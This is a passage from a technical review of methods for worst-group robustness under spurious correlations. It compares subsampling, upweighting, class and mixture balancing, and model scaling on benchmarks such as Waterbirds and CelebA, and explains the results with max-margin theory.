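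Discarding data may also help explain why group DRO usually beat last-layer retraining in the *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. Most of the study's training sets had only 800 images. Group DRO used all of them, while last-layer retraining used a small balanced subset with the same number of minority examples. But group DRO also retrained the whole network, so the comparison can't separate the two causes.

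### Random and balanced subsets of the same size

None of these experiments separates the benefit of balancing the data from the benefit of having less of it. Dharmasiri and colleagues provide some evidence on this in their study of coreset selection, which means choosing a small part of a dataset to train on instead of the whole. They included two simple baselines. "R" balances the classes and then picks examples at random. "R-Gbal" also balances the groups within each class as far as possible without repeating any example. R-Gbal needs labels for the spurious attribute, so the researchers treated it as an upper bound rather than a competitor.

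The experiments used ordinary ERM and the same number of updates at every subset size, without tuning each method separately. The table gives worst-group accuracy for the random subset first and the group-balanced subset second.

| Share of the data kept | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 44.7 / 89.0 | 47.2 / 83.3 | 32.5 / 62.3 | 66.6 / 75.0 |
| 10% | 40.5 / 88.6 | 75.6 / 76.1 | 58.4 / 63.2 | 77.9 / 72.2 |
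| 40% | 58.2 / 83.3 | 58.9 / 71.1 | 60.5 / 57.6 | 77.4 / 72.0 |
| 60% | 67.3 / 77.6 | 73.3 / 56.7 | 58.0 / 65.5 | 72.4 / 70.8 |

At 5%, group balancing does better on all four datasets, and on Waterbirds by 44 points. Its average accuracy on Waterbirds is only about 3 points lower (92.2% against 95.3%). So training on less data does not help by itself, and the mix of groups matters a great deal.

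The 44 points exaggerate the effect of balance, though, because the balanced subset also has about nine times as many examples of the hardest group, waterbirds on land. A 5% subset of Waterbirds has about 240 images. A random one would contain only about six waterbirds on land, whereas the balanced one contains all 56. Someone deciding whether to subsample already has all 56 and would otherwise keep the whole dataset.

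The balanced column is more informative for that decision. As the subset grows from 5% to 60% of Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy falls from 89.0% to 77.6%. The larger subset still contains all 56 waterbirds on land, and it has more landbirds on water (184 instead of about 60). It mainly adds birds in front of their usual background. Adding these images lowered worst-group accuracy by 11 points, which is fairly direct evidence that discarding common examples can help under plain ERM.

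The other columns are less consistent. Random subsets did better than balanced ones on CivilComments at every size above 5%, and on CelebA at 60%. The CelebA scores for random subsets also rise from 47.2% to 75.6% and then fall to 58.9% as the subset grows. This suggests a lot of noise, so differences of five or even ten points in this table may not be meaningful.

Dharmasiri and colleagues also found that the choice of examples within each group matters. They scored each image by how far an earlier model's prediction was from the correct label. In small balanced subsets, keeping the highest-scoring images gave worse robustness on Waterbirds than keeping random ones. They suggested that very difficult images are often mislabelled or too unusual to learn from, a problem that plain random subsampling avoids.

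### Does the balance have to be exact?

The 10% subset of Waterbirds is not fully balanced. Only 56 waterbirds on land are available, so the subset must include about 184 on water, more than three times as many. Its worst-group accuracy is still 88.6%, almost the same as at 5%.

Theoretical work supports the same conclusion. In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked whether equal groups are the only good training mix. In their model, each input has one feature that follows the class and one that follows the spurious attribute. Both features have normally distributed noise, and in the main example they are equally easy to read. They worked out the best linear classifier for any given mix of the four groups, then calculated its accuracy on balanced test data.

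They did this for a grid of 49³ (about 118,000) mixes. Equal groups gave an average accuracy across groups of 92.1%, and the best tenth of all mixes reached at least 91.8%. Many quite uneven mixes were therefore nearly as good as equal groups, and the researchers saw the same pattern on variants of Waterbirds. They also derived a formula for which group to add data to next, and following it is often not the most direct way to reach balance.

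The calculation assumes the best possible classifier for the training mix, so it leaves out errors caused by having few examples. Those errors are the main drawback of subsampling, which if anything makes the result more useful. If a ratio of two or three to one does almost no harm, a practitioner could keep several times as many examples of the larger groups. That might matter most on datasets like MultiNLI, where strict group subsampling discards nearly all the data.

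### How far ahead are newer methods?

Two recent methods indicate the current best published scores. One is SCER, from *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, which adds two terms to group DRO's loss. These terms push the last layer away from features that vary with the spurious attribute and towards features that vary with the class.

The other comes from *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026). The method splits the training data into two halves, according to how closely each example resembles the average of its own class compared with that of the other class. It then searches for a classifier that works in both halves. Finally, it refits the last layer on validation data with equal weight on each group, so one of the strongest recent methods still includes group balancing.

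| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group subsampling, Idrissi and colleagues | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | 71.8 |
| Group subsampling, Pezeshki and colleagues | 87.1 | 83.9 | 52.4 | 71.1 |
| SCER | 91.2 | 91.4 | 76.8 | 74.0 |
| ProME | 93.1 | 89.3 | not tested | 78.7 |

The scores for SCER, ProME and group subsampling come from separate experiments. Taken at face value, they put SCER 4.5 points ahead of the better group-subsampling results on average, and ProME 4.9 points ahead on the three datasets it shares with them. The SCER comparison has no row for group subsampling and takes most of its baseline scores from Yang and colleagues. Wang and colleagues describe their main table as "reported rather than controlled comparisons".

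Papers commonly reuse published baseline scores instead of rerunning the methods. Garg and colleagues did not retrain group DRO on any dataset, and *SAGE* takes its Waterbirds and CelebA baselines from the original papers. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) combines scores from a shared benchmark with scores from individual papers, and one of its group DRO rows repeats figures Liu and colleagues published in 2021.

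Copying scores from other papers can mislead because the same method's results vary between experiments. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is 78.6% in the scores SCER takes from Yang and colleagues, 86.5% in the XRM experiments, 87.1% in those of Idrissi and colleagues and 91.4% in *Just Train Twice*. This range of almost 13 points is much wider than the gap between subsampling and the newest methods.

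A second SCER experiment allows a better estimate. It used the set-up of an earlier paper that had run group DRO with early stopping, and compared SCER's results with that paper's scores. SCER's lead over group DRO was 1.0 points on Waterbirds, 1.3 on CelebA, 4.4 on MultiNLI and 2.5 on coarse CivilComments. Adding each lead to the difference between group DRO and group subsampling in the two experiments above gives a rough gap between SCER and group subsampling on each dataset. The two methods are about level on Waterbirds. SCER is ahead by 3 to 6 points on CelebA, by 1 to 5 on CivilComments, and by at least 13 on MultiNLI.

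## How far does balancing the classes alone go?

Class balancing needs no labels for the spurious attribute. It can help when the worst group belongs to a rare class, but it leaves the link between class and attribute in place. Class upsampling and upweighting can lose their benefit during long training, and class subsampling can do harm when a small group belongs to the larger class.

### What equal classes change

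Hill and colleagues point out that groups are subdivisions of classes, so balancing the classes also balances the groups to some degree. In Waterbirds, CelebA and coarse CivilComments, the smallest group belongs to the smaller class, so giving that class more weight also gives the group more weight. MultiNLI's classes are already equal in size, so class balancing changes almost nothing.

The table shows the effect of class subsampling on the two image datasets. The reduced counts for landbirds and for people who aren't blond are averages over random draws.

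| Group | Full dataset | After class subsampling |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA: not blond, female | 71,629 (44.0%) | 12,550 (25.9%) |
| CelebA: not blond, male | 66,874 (41.1%) | 11,717 (24.1%) |
| CelebA: blond, female | 22,880 (14.1%) | 22,880 (47.1%) |
| CelebA: blond, male | 1,387 (0.9%) | 1,387 (2.9%) |
| Waterbirds: landbirds on land | 3,498 (73.0%) | 1,057 (47.5%) |
| Waterbirds: landbirds on water | 184 (3.8%) | 56 (2.5%) |
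| Waterbirds: waterbirds on land | 56 (1.2%) | 56 (2.5%) |
| Waterbirds: waterbirds on water | 1,057 (22.0%) | 1,057 (47.5%) |

In CelebA, balancing the classes by subsampling keeps all 1,387 blond men and more than triples their share of the data. But 65% of the women in the reduced set are blond, compared with 11% of the men. In one respect, gender has become a better shortcut. In the full dataset, "not blond" is the best guess for both women and men, so using gender alone is no better than a constant guess. In the reduced set, guessing "blond" for every woman and "not blond" for every man is right 71% of the time, compared with 50% for a constant guess.

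Blond men can still benefit, as the odds form of Bayes' theorem shows. Let *y* = 1 be the rarer class:

$$\frac{P(y=1 \mid a)}{P(y=0 \mid a)} = \frac{P(a \mid y=1)}{P(a \mid y=0)} \cdot \frac{P(y=1)}{P(y=0)}$$

Class balancing sets the last ratio to one but doesn't change the one before it, because it keeps or discards the examples of a class without regard to their attribute. In CelebA, the odds against a man being blond fall from 48 to 1 to about 8 to 1, so a classifier needs much weaker evidence from the hair to recognise a blond man. The odds for women shift by the same factor, so a woman's odds of being blond are still 15.4 times a man's. Group balancing would make the two odds equal.

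In Waterbirds, balancing the classes helps one small group and hurts the other. On land backgrounds, the odds against a waterbird fall from 62:1 to 19:1. On water backgrounds, the odds against a landbird rise from 6:1 to 19:1. Subsampling also cuts the number of landbirds on water from 184 to about 56. A rule that looks only at the background is still right for 95% of the images.

The odds ratio that remains after class balancing roughly indicates how much is left to correct. It is about 359 in Waterbirds, 15.4 in CelebA and only 2.3 in coarse CivilComments, so class balancing should come closest to group balancing on CivilComments. Results from last-layer retraining, which a later section covers, fit this prediction. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023) reports a worst-group accuracy on CivilComments of 80.4% with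 class balancing and 81.8% with group balancing. On CelebA, the figures are 73.7% and 87.0%.

*Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (Hackstein and Bender, 2025) explains that a very small class can also create misleading cues. Suppose a feature takes one of two values with equal probability, whatever the class. The chance that all *n* examples of the rare class share the same value is 2<sup>1−*n*</sup>, which is 6% for five examples and 0.2% for ten. An image has many features, so some may seem to mark the class by coincidence. Upweighting the few examples doesn't add new ones that would show the pattern to be a coincidence. This is less of a problem for the rare classes in the benchmarks, which each have more than a thousand examples.

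### What happens when training runs to the end

Many published results come from models whose training stopped at the epoch with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. In 2024, LaBonte and colleagues studied class balancing without this early stopping. They used a pretrained ConvNeXt-V2 Base, an image network with 88 million parameters, for Waterbirds and CelebA, and a pretrained BERT Base for CivilComments.

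Each dataset had one fixed set of hyperparameters. Training lasted 100 epochs on Waterbirds and 20 on the other two, and ended with a training loss of about 0.0001 on Waterbirds and 0.001 on the others. On CelebA, 20 epochs meant about three times as many updates as usual. The researchers ran everything with three random seeds and repeated the image experiments with two other families of networks, ResNet and Swin Transformer. The choice of network changed the accuracies but rarely the ranking of the balancing techniques.

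In a conference poster by LaBonte and colleagues, upsampling and upweighting raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments at first, but it then collapsed and ended no higher than under ERM. Subsampling did best on CelebA but lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, where the other two techniques avoided the collapse.

The team's 2023 experiments used ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text, also without early stopping. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of worst-group accuracy over three runs.

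| Training method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.4 ± 1.0 | 44.1 ± 0.9 | 63.8 ± 6.2 |
| Class upsampling | 72.6 ± 3.2 | 66.3 ± 3.2 | 60.2 ± 2.7 |

On CelebA, upsampling was still 22 points ahead of ERM at the end, so the collapse there was far from complete. LaBonte and colleagues attribute the worse result in 2024 to the longer training. On CivilComments, upsampling had no benefit left. The 2023 paper by LaBonte and colleagues lists a published score of 78.9% for class upsampling with early stopping on that dataset. This suggests that training too long lowered the score by almost 19 points, although the two scores come from different experiments.

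The collapse also matters for JTT, which assumes that worst-group accuracy is low after brief training and improves with further training. In 2023 the team had found that it instead fell during training on CivilComments. They later traced this to class upsampling, and concluded that JTT's assumption may hold only with a suitable form of class balancing.

The 2024 paper credits Idrissi and colleagues with noticing such a collapse only in a synthetic example, but they also reported that class upsampling, group upsampling and group DRO peaked early and then declined on the real benchmarks. In the best runs of each method, both forms of subsampling held up better over long training. When they considered only runs with weak weight decay and no early stopping, average worst-group accuracy fell by 8.5 points for class subsampling and 6.5 for class upsampling. Averages over four datasets can hide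 a collapse on one of them, so this doesn't contradict the earlier finding, but it suggests that class subsampling also benefits from regularisation or early stopping.

### Does overfitting explain the collapse?

LaBonte and colleagues believe the network overfits to the smallest group in the rare class. If each epoch draws as many examples as the dataset contains, class upsampling shows the network each blond face about 67 times over 20 epochs, and every other face about 12 times. Each toxic comment appears about 88 times. Because there are few blond men, the network can memorise each one instead of learning what blond hair looks like on a man, and then fail on new photographs.

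A later experiment by Hill and colleagues, a team with several of the same members, partly supports this. They balanced the groups instead of the classes. On CelebA, upsampling this way shows the network each image of a blond man almost 600 times in 20 epochs. Worst-group accuracy again fell sharply during training on CelebA and CivilComments with both upsampling and upweighting, but not with subsampling.

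Repetition can't fully explain the collapse, though. On Waterbirds, 100 epochs of group upsampling use each image of a waterbird on land more than 2,000 times, yet there was no collapse. On MultiNLI, group upweighting collapsed and group upsampling did not, even though a given example has the same average weight under both. Hill and colleagues suggest that upweighting puts too much emphasis on noisy examples from the rare groups in MultiNLI. A direct test of the overfitting account would compare training and test accuracy for blond men during the collapse.

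### Why does class subsampling hurt on Waterbirds?

According to LaBonte and colleagues, the effect of class subsampling depends on which class the small groups belong to. CelebA's only very small group, blond men, is in the smaller class. Subsampling keeps all of them and discards faces from two large groups of similar size. In Waterbirds, one small group, landbirds on water, is in the larger class. Subsampling discards about 70% of these images and reduces the group's share of the data.

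The falling share doesn't explain the harm by itself. Class upsampling also lowers the share of landbirds on water in each batch to 2.5%, but it draws on all 184 images of them instead of 56. It scored 86.1% on Waterbirds in Idrissi and colleagues' experiments, compared with 82.4% for class subsampling.

Group subsampling also leaves 56 landbirds on water, yet it scored 89.1%, so 56 images is not too few in itself. Group subsampling leaves only 56 images in each of the other groups too, so the background no longer predicts the class. The harm from class subsampling therefore seems to come from removing most of the landbirds on water while the background is still a good predictor, because the network then needs many counterexamples to learn not to rely on it.

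### Mixture balancing

To avoid both problems, LaBonte and colleagues proposed a compromise called mixture balancing:

1. Discard random examples from the larger class until the classes reach a chosen ratio, such as 3 to 1.
2. Upsample the smaller class, so that batches contain equal numbers of each class on average.

A ratio of 1 to 1 gives plain subsampling, and the original ratio gives plain upsampling. On CivilComments, a ratio of 3 to 1 keeps all 30,515 toxic comments and about 91,500 of the 238,523 non-toxic ones. Training then draws a given toxic comment three times as often as a given non-toxic one, compared with 7.8 times under plain upsampling. On Waterbirds, a ratio of 2 to 1 keeps about 111 landbirds on water, twice as many as plain subsampling.

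These ratios were the best on the two datasets, with worst-group accuracies of 77.6% on CivilComments and 81.1% on Waterbirds. Mixture balancing beat subsampling, upsampling and upweighting on both. Its lead on Waterbirds was small, as plain upsampling reached 79.9%, and with three runs the difference could easily be due to chance. On CelebA, plain subsampling was best at 74.1%, although mixture balancing made the collapse much milder.

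The researchers also tried skipping the first step and drawing the classes in an uneven ratio from the full dataset. This did worse, which they attributed to the classes remaining unequal in training.

Hackstein and Bender provide some independent support for an intermediate ratio, although they weren't testing mixture balancing. They used Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals, and made the hospital a spurious attribute by taking 90% of the rare class and 10% of the common class from one hospital. The rare class always had 100 images, the common class had 1 to 30 times as many, and training always used class-balanced batches. Average accuracy across the four groups was lowest with equal classes, rose at moderate ratios and dropped again at 30 to 1. They did not report worst-group accuracy for this experiment, so it supports the general idea more than any particular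 ratio.

### Should practitioners use class subsampling?

Idrissi and colleagues advised against class subsampling because it seemed to do consistently worse than the alternatives, including ERM. They suggested that the random draw could easily miss the worst group altogether. That is very unlikely on the dataset versions described here. In CelebA and coarse CivilComments, the smallest group belongs to the class that subsampling keeps whole. In Waterbirds, a random draw would nearly always keep between 40 and 70 of the landbirds on water.

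Their scores are also weaker evidence against them than the advice suggests. On CelebA, class subsampling matched ERM. On MultiNLI it scored 2.7 points lower, but balancing those classes removes only 309 of 206,175 sentence pairs, so chance or tuning probably explains most of that gap. On Waterbirds it scored 3.1 points lower, a similar gap, though the position of the small groups there gives a reason to expect a deficit.

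The exception is CivilComments, where class subsampling scored 10 points below ERM. Both groups of non-toxic comments are large in the coarse version, so LaBonte and colleagues' explanation doesn't predict this. Perhaps Idrissi and colleagues scored the eight identities separately, which would create smaller groups. They mention the coarse version only when discussing how to train group DRO.

The way the two teams trained their models helps explain their different recommendations. Idrissi and colleagues tuned every method, including its stopping point, on validation data with group labels. They could therefore stop upsampling before it collapsed and still benefit from using all the data. LaBonte and colleagues trained to the end with fixed settings, which put upsampling at a disadvantage on the datasets where it collapses.

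Class upsampling with early stopping seems the better choice when group labels are available for validation. Without them, class subsampling is reasonable if the larger class has no small groups, but this is hard to check. Mixture balancing may be the practical choice, because its ratio can be tuned on worst-class accuracy, which needs no group labels. On all three datasets, selecting by worst-class accuracy gave the same technique and ratio as selecting by worst-group accuracy.

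Careful tuning may matter more than any of these choices. The best scores in the 2024 experiments were 74.1% on CelebA and 81.1% on Waterbirds. Idrissi and colleagues got higher scores, 79.7% and 85.5%, from tuned ERM, although the two teams used different networks.

### What remains unequal after class balancing

The poster by LaBonte and colleagues acknowledges that class balancing improves worst-group accuracy less than more targeted methods do. To look for a reason, LaBonte and colleagues examined the features that the network passes to its last layer. For each group they computed the covariance matrix of these features, which describes how widely the examples spread out. Its largest eigenvalue, *λ*<sub>1</sub>, is the variance in the direction of greatest spread. They then compared the smaller and larger groups within each class *y*:

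$$\rho^{(y)} = \frac{\lambda_1(\text{smaller group in } y)}{\lambda_1(\text{larger group in } y)}$$

Even with the best balancing technique for each dataset, this ratio was at least one in every class, except in a single run on CelebA, so the smaller group was usually more spread out. The class with the highest ratio usually also had the largest accuracy gap between its groups.

This could mean that the network learns less consistent features for rare groups, which would make them harder to classify. But part of the effect may be statistical, because small samples tend to inflate the largest eigenvalue, and Waterbirds has only 56 training images of waterbirds on land. Comparing equal-sized samples from each group would help separate the two explanations.

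### Do larger models help?

Class balancing also affects how worst-group accuracy changes with model size. LaBonte and colleagues trained six sizes of ConvNeXt-V2 and five of BERT, from about 3 million to 100 million parameters. With a suitable form of class balancing, larger models generally had higher worst-group accuracy. It rose by up to 12 points among models large enough to fit every training example and by up to 40 points among smaller ones.

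Worst-group accuracy stayed flat or fell as models grew when the classes were not balanced or the balancing technique was unsuitable. The largest declines were on CivilComments. Average training accuracy rose with model size in every case, so tracking it would not have revealed the problem.

On Waterbirds and CelebA, worst-group accuracy kept improving well after the models could fit all the training data, while on CivilComments it declined slightly after that point. On MultiNLI, even the largest BERT never fitted all the data, and larger models did much better. That improvement did not come from class balancing, because MultiNLI's classes were already equal in size.

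These results qualify two earlier claims about scale. In 2020, Sagawa and colleagues found that making a ResNet-18 wider reduced worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA. *The effect of model size on worst-group generalization* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2021) found that making pretrained models larger did no harm. LaBonte and colleagues argue that this second conclusion was too pessimistic because the study didn't balance the classes.

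The researchers repeated the ResNet experiments of Pham and colleagues with class balancing, using five networks from ResNet-18 to ResNet-152. On Waterbirds, balancing made the gains from larger networks much clearer, whether the researchers trained the whole network or only its last layer. On CelebA, balancing raised worst-group accuracy at every size but didn't change the trend across sizes.

The comparison with Pham and colleagues is fairly direct and shows that class imbalance can hide a benefit of scale. The disagreement with the 2020 result is harder to interpret because earlier work mostly trained small models from scratch or fitted only the last layer of pretrained ones. Pretraining, full fine-tuning and class balancing could each explain part of the difference.

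## Why can throwing data away work better than upweighting rare examples?

A large network can fit every training example whatever its weight, so upweighting rare examples has less and less effect as training continues. Discarding an example removes its influence permanently. This explains how upweighting can fail, but not why discarding common examples helps the small groups. Researchers have proposed that discarding them makes the spurious attribute a less efficient shortcut, or that it stops large groups from pushing the decision boundary towards small ones. Both explanations come from simple linear models and apply only partly to real networks.

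### Why weights fade

The effect is easiest to see in logistic regression, which computes a score *w*·*x* for each input and predicts the class from the sign of the score. With labels *y* of +1 and −1, the loss on an example is log(1 + exp(−*y* *w*·*x*)). Suppose the training data are linearly separable, so that some *w* classifies every example correctly. Doubling that *w* doubles every score and lowers the loss. The loss therefore has no minimum at any finite *w*, and training keeps increasing the length of *w*.

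Only the direction of *w* affects the predictions. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent without regularisation follows

$$w(t) = \hat{w}\,\log t + \rho(t)$$

where *t* is the number of steps and *ŵ* is the shortest vector that gives every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. This vector defines the maximum-margin classifier, the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest training points. The remainder *ρ*(*t*) grows much more slowly than log *t*, so the direction of *w* converges to that of *ŵ*.

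The loss on a correctly classified example shrinks exponentially with its score. An example with a score of 10 contributes about 22,000 times as much to the gradient as one with a score of 20. Eventually, only the points nearest the boundary, known as support vectors, affect its direction.

A weight can't change this limit. Multiplying an example's loss by a constant *c* has the same effect as lowering its score by log *c*:

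$$c\,\exp(-y\,w\cdot x) = \exp\bigl(-(y\,w\cdot x - \log c)\bigr)$$

The reduction stays fixed while the scores keep growing, so the weights shift the boundary less and less. In a one-dimensional example, one class has a point at −1 and the other has a point at +1 with a weight of 62.5, which is roughly how much more a waterbird on land counts than a landbird on land under group upweighting in Waterbirds. Without weights, the best boundary is at 0. With them, it is at −0.41 when the classifier's slope is 5 and at −0.04 when the slope is 50.

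Deleting data can change the limit, which is the maximum-margin boundary, but only if it removes a support vector.

In this theory, the effect of the weights fades very slowly. The slope grows with log *t*, so raising it from 5 to 50 would take about 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> times as many steps. The distance to the maximum-margin direction shrinks like 1/log *t*, while the loss shrinks like 1/*t*. No real training run reaches the limit the theorem describes, so experiments are needed to measure how far the effect has faded when training stops. Soudry and colleagues point out that adaptive methods such as Adam, a common choice for language models, change the limit.

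### Do weights fade in deep networks?

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested this on nonlinear networks. They trained a small convolutional network for 1,000 epochs to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 images of each, and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. The weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs early in training, but had no clear effect by the end.

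The differently weighted models also made similar predictions on individual images. On average, 82% of the 17 weightings agreed on the label of a test image, compared with 78% agreement among runs that shared a weighting but started from different random values. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first comes from majority votes over nine runs, which removes some of the randomness. Even so, changing the weighting hugely seems to have affected predictions no more than changing the random seed.

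The effect of the weights took a long time to fade in their experiments too. BERT's predictions on a paraphrase recognition task took more than 100 epochs to settle. People usually fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, when the weights still have an effect.

An ℓ2 penalty preserved some of the weights' influence, which fits the theory because the penalty stops the scores from growing without limit. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and doesn't limit the scores, preserved none. Batch normalisation, which rescales the activity inside a network, preserved some, but Byrd and Lipton could not determine why. This matters for the image benchmarks because ResNet-50 includes batch normalisation.

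Deleting examples from one class changed the network's predictions, but weighting the loss to compensate did not restore the balance. Byrd and Lipton suggested subsampling as a possible alternative to weighting, at least for large datasets.

Later work supports the main finding. A small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), again found that weighting had a strong effect early in training that later faded. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explained the finding formally by the same bias towards large margins. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) notes, however, that when training is finite, weights still affect the bound on test error, through the margin and through how well they match the training data to the target.

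### What happens to balancing without regularisation?

Byrd and Lipton weighted whole classes, and their data had no spurious attribute. Idrissi and colleagues ran a more relevant test on the four standard benchmarks. They reselected each method's best model without early stopping, using only runs with a weight decay of 0.0001, the smallest value they tried. The table shows worst-group accuracy averaged over the four datasets. The last column is the original score minus the drop in accuracy.

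| Method | Tuned freely | Loss | Weak regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.5 | 9.4 | 64.1 |
| JTT | 74.1 | 9.9 | 64.2 |
| Class upsampling | 76.2 | 6.5 | 69.7 |
| Class subsampling | 69.6 | 8.5 | 61.1 |
| Group upsampling | 78.4 | 12.0 | 66.4 |
| Group subsampling | 78.8 | 1.5 | 77.3 |
| Group DRO | 80.5 | 10.3 | 70.2 |

The performance of group subsampling barely dropped. Its lead over ERM grew from 5 points to 13, while the lead of group upsampling shrank from 5 points to 2, as we would expect if the effect of the upsampling weights fades. The changing weights of group DRO also gave little protection.

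But fading weights can't fully explain the drop, because ERM has no weights to fade and still lost 9.4 points, nearly as much as group DRO. Class upsampling lost less than ERM. Much of the drop must come from something that long training does to every method that keeps the full dataset.

Group subsampling also had a shorter training run in this comparison because its epochs are shorter. Over 360 epochs on Waterbirds, it processes about 81,000 images, compared with 1.7 million for methods that keep the full dataset. This difference may explain some of its stability. Class subsampling also had shorter epochs and still lost 8.5 points, so a smaller dataset alone doesn't seem to explain the stability. Running both kinds of balancing for the same number of updates would show how much the length of training matters.

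The hyperparameters of the best runs also fit the theory. On Waterbirds, group upsampling did best with a weight decay of 1 and only three epochs of training, while group subsampling did best with a weight decay of 0.01 and 175 epochs.

### Is early stopping a form of subsampling?

Idrissi and colleagues extended the argument they had made about MultiNLI, that early-stopped upsampling resembles subsampling, to balancing in general. Upsampling draws examples with replacement. If a group has *N* examples and training has drawn from it *k* times, the expected number of distinct examples seen is

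$$N\left(1-\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)^{k}\right)$$

CelebA's largest group has 71,629 photographs of women who aren't blond. Group upsampling takes a quarter of its draws from this group, or about 40,700 per epoch. By the formula, the network would see 43% of the group after one epoch and 82% after three. Idrissi and colleagues report 44% for three epochs, which is close to the correct figure for one. In their list of best settings, the winning CelebA run stops after 6.2 epochs, by which time the network would have seen 97% of the group.

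The next table applies the formula to the best group-upsampling run on each dataset, assuming that each epoch has as many draws as the dataset has examples. For CivilComments, the calculation uses the coarse groups.

| Dataset | Best stopping point (epochs) | Largest group seen by upsampling | Largest group kept by subsampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 3.0 | 64% | 1.6% |
| CelebA | 6.2 | 97% | 1.9% |
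| MultiNLI | 2.0 | 64% | 2.3% |
| CivilComments | 3.0 | 74% | 8.6% |

The resemblance is therefore weak. Upsampling on CelebA would have to stop after about 3% of the first epoch to show a network as few faces from the common groups as subsampling does.

Early stopping more likely helps because the scores are still small, so the weights still have an effect. The best group-upsampling runs on all four datasets also used the lowest learning rate available, which further slows how fast the scores grow. Early stopping doesn't prevent repetition, since the best CelebA run would have drawn each photograph of a blond man about 180 times.

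### Why do large models rely on the spurious attribute?

Fading weights explain why upweighted and ordinary training can end with similar classifiers, but not why those classifiers do badly on small groups. Sagawa and colleagues proposed in 2020 that large models fit the training data with as little memorisation as possible, and that relying on the spurious attribute often requires less memorisation.

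They began by varying model size under group upweighting. On CelebA, they trained a small ResNet at widths from 1 to 96. The narrowest network had a worst-group test error of 25.6%, although it misclassified 12.4% of its worst training group. The wide networks had no training errors, but their worst-group test error was above 60%. On Waterbirds, they fitted logistic regression to random combinations of features from a fixed network. The best model used 90 combinations and had a worst-group error of 26.6%. Among models large enough to fit all the training data, the lowest worst-group error was 42.4%. Average error fell as model size increased on both datasets.

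The large models classified the rare training examples correctly but failed on new ones like them, as we would expect if they had memorised the training examples. To find the cause, Sagawa and colleagues built an artificial dataset of 3,000 points. Each point has a label *y* and an attribute *a*, both either +1 or −1, with 100 core features centred on *y* and 100 spurious features centred on *a*. The attribute matches the label for 90% of the points. The core features are much noisier, with a variance of 100, compared with 1 for the spurious features.

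This favours the spurious features because, by a rough count, a model that relies on them has fewer points to memorise. Averaging a point's spurious features reveals its attribute almost perfectly, so the model must memorise only the 300 points where attribute and label differ. Averaging the core features gives the correct label for 84% of the points, so a model that relies on those must memorise about 476. Group subsampling keeps all 300 mismatched points and 300 of the others.

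| Points to memorise when relying on | Full data (3,000 points) | After group subsampling (600 points) |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious features | 300 | 300 |
| Core features | about 476 | about 95 |

After discarding data, a model that relies on the shortcut has to memorise as many points as before, but one that relies on the core features has to memorise four fifths fewer. Upweighting changes neither number, because a point needs memorising whatever its weight. This count is simplified, since a model also has to leave a margin around the points it gets right, but it captures the argument.

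In the simulations, the best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while the error of very large models levelled off at about 55%. Increasing model size stopped being harmful when the researchers made the groups equal or replaced the spurious features with pure noise. It was harmful only when the shortcut was common enough in the data and at least as informative as the core features.

### How a preference for small weights limits memorisation

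Sagawa and colleagues then proved a version of this for a linear model with one core feature, one spurious feature and many features of pure noise. The maximum-margin classifier is the solution to

$$\min_{w}\ \|w\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i\,(w\cdot x_i) \ge 1 \ \text{ for every } i$$

With enough noise features, the noise vectors of any two points are nearly at right angles. Adding a little of one point's noise to *w* therefore corrects the prediction for that point and hardly affects the others. Each correction adds a similar amount to the squared length of *w*, so the shortest *w* is roughly the one that memorises the fewest points.

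They showed that some classifier using only the spurious feature has a squared length of at most a constant plus a multiple of the number of minority points. Any classifier using only the core feature has a squared length of at least a multiple of the total number of points, so the spurious solution is shorter when minority points are rare enough. Under the conditions of their theorem, a sufficiently large model then has a worst-group error of at least two thirds. A model without the noise features can't memorise anything, and upweighting keeps its worst-group error below a quarter.

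The theorem requires the majority groups to outnumber the minority groups by at least 2,000 to 1, but the ratio in Waterbirds is only 19 to 1. The proof therefore shows that the mechanism can cause severe failures, but the evidence that it affects the benchmarks has to come from the experiments.

Those experiments support it fairly well. Sagawa and colleagues found that increasing model size lowered worst-group error when they trained on group-subsampled data. On CelebA, a large network trained on 3.4% of the photographs had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best upweighted network. Their average errors were almost the same, at 11.1% and 11.3%, so discarding over 96% of the data did not raise average error, although the upweighted network was very small.

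### How larger samples push the boundary

Chaudhuri and colleagues proposed an explanation that doesn't involve memorisation. In one dimension, the maximum-margin boundary lies halfway between the highest training point of the lower class and the lowest training point of the upper class. These points are the extremes of their samples, and the extremes of a larger sample usually lie further out.

They measured how far a sample reaches with the tail function

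$$U(n) = F^{-1}\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)$$

where *F* is the cumulative distribution function. It gives the level that a single draw exceeds with probability 1/*n*, which is roughly where the largest of *n* draws falls. For a normal distribution, *U*(100) is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean and *U*(10,000) is 3.72.

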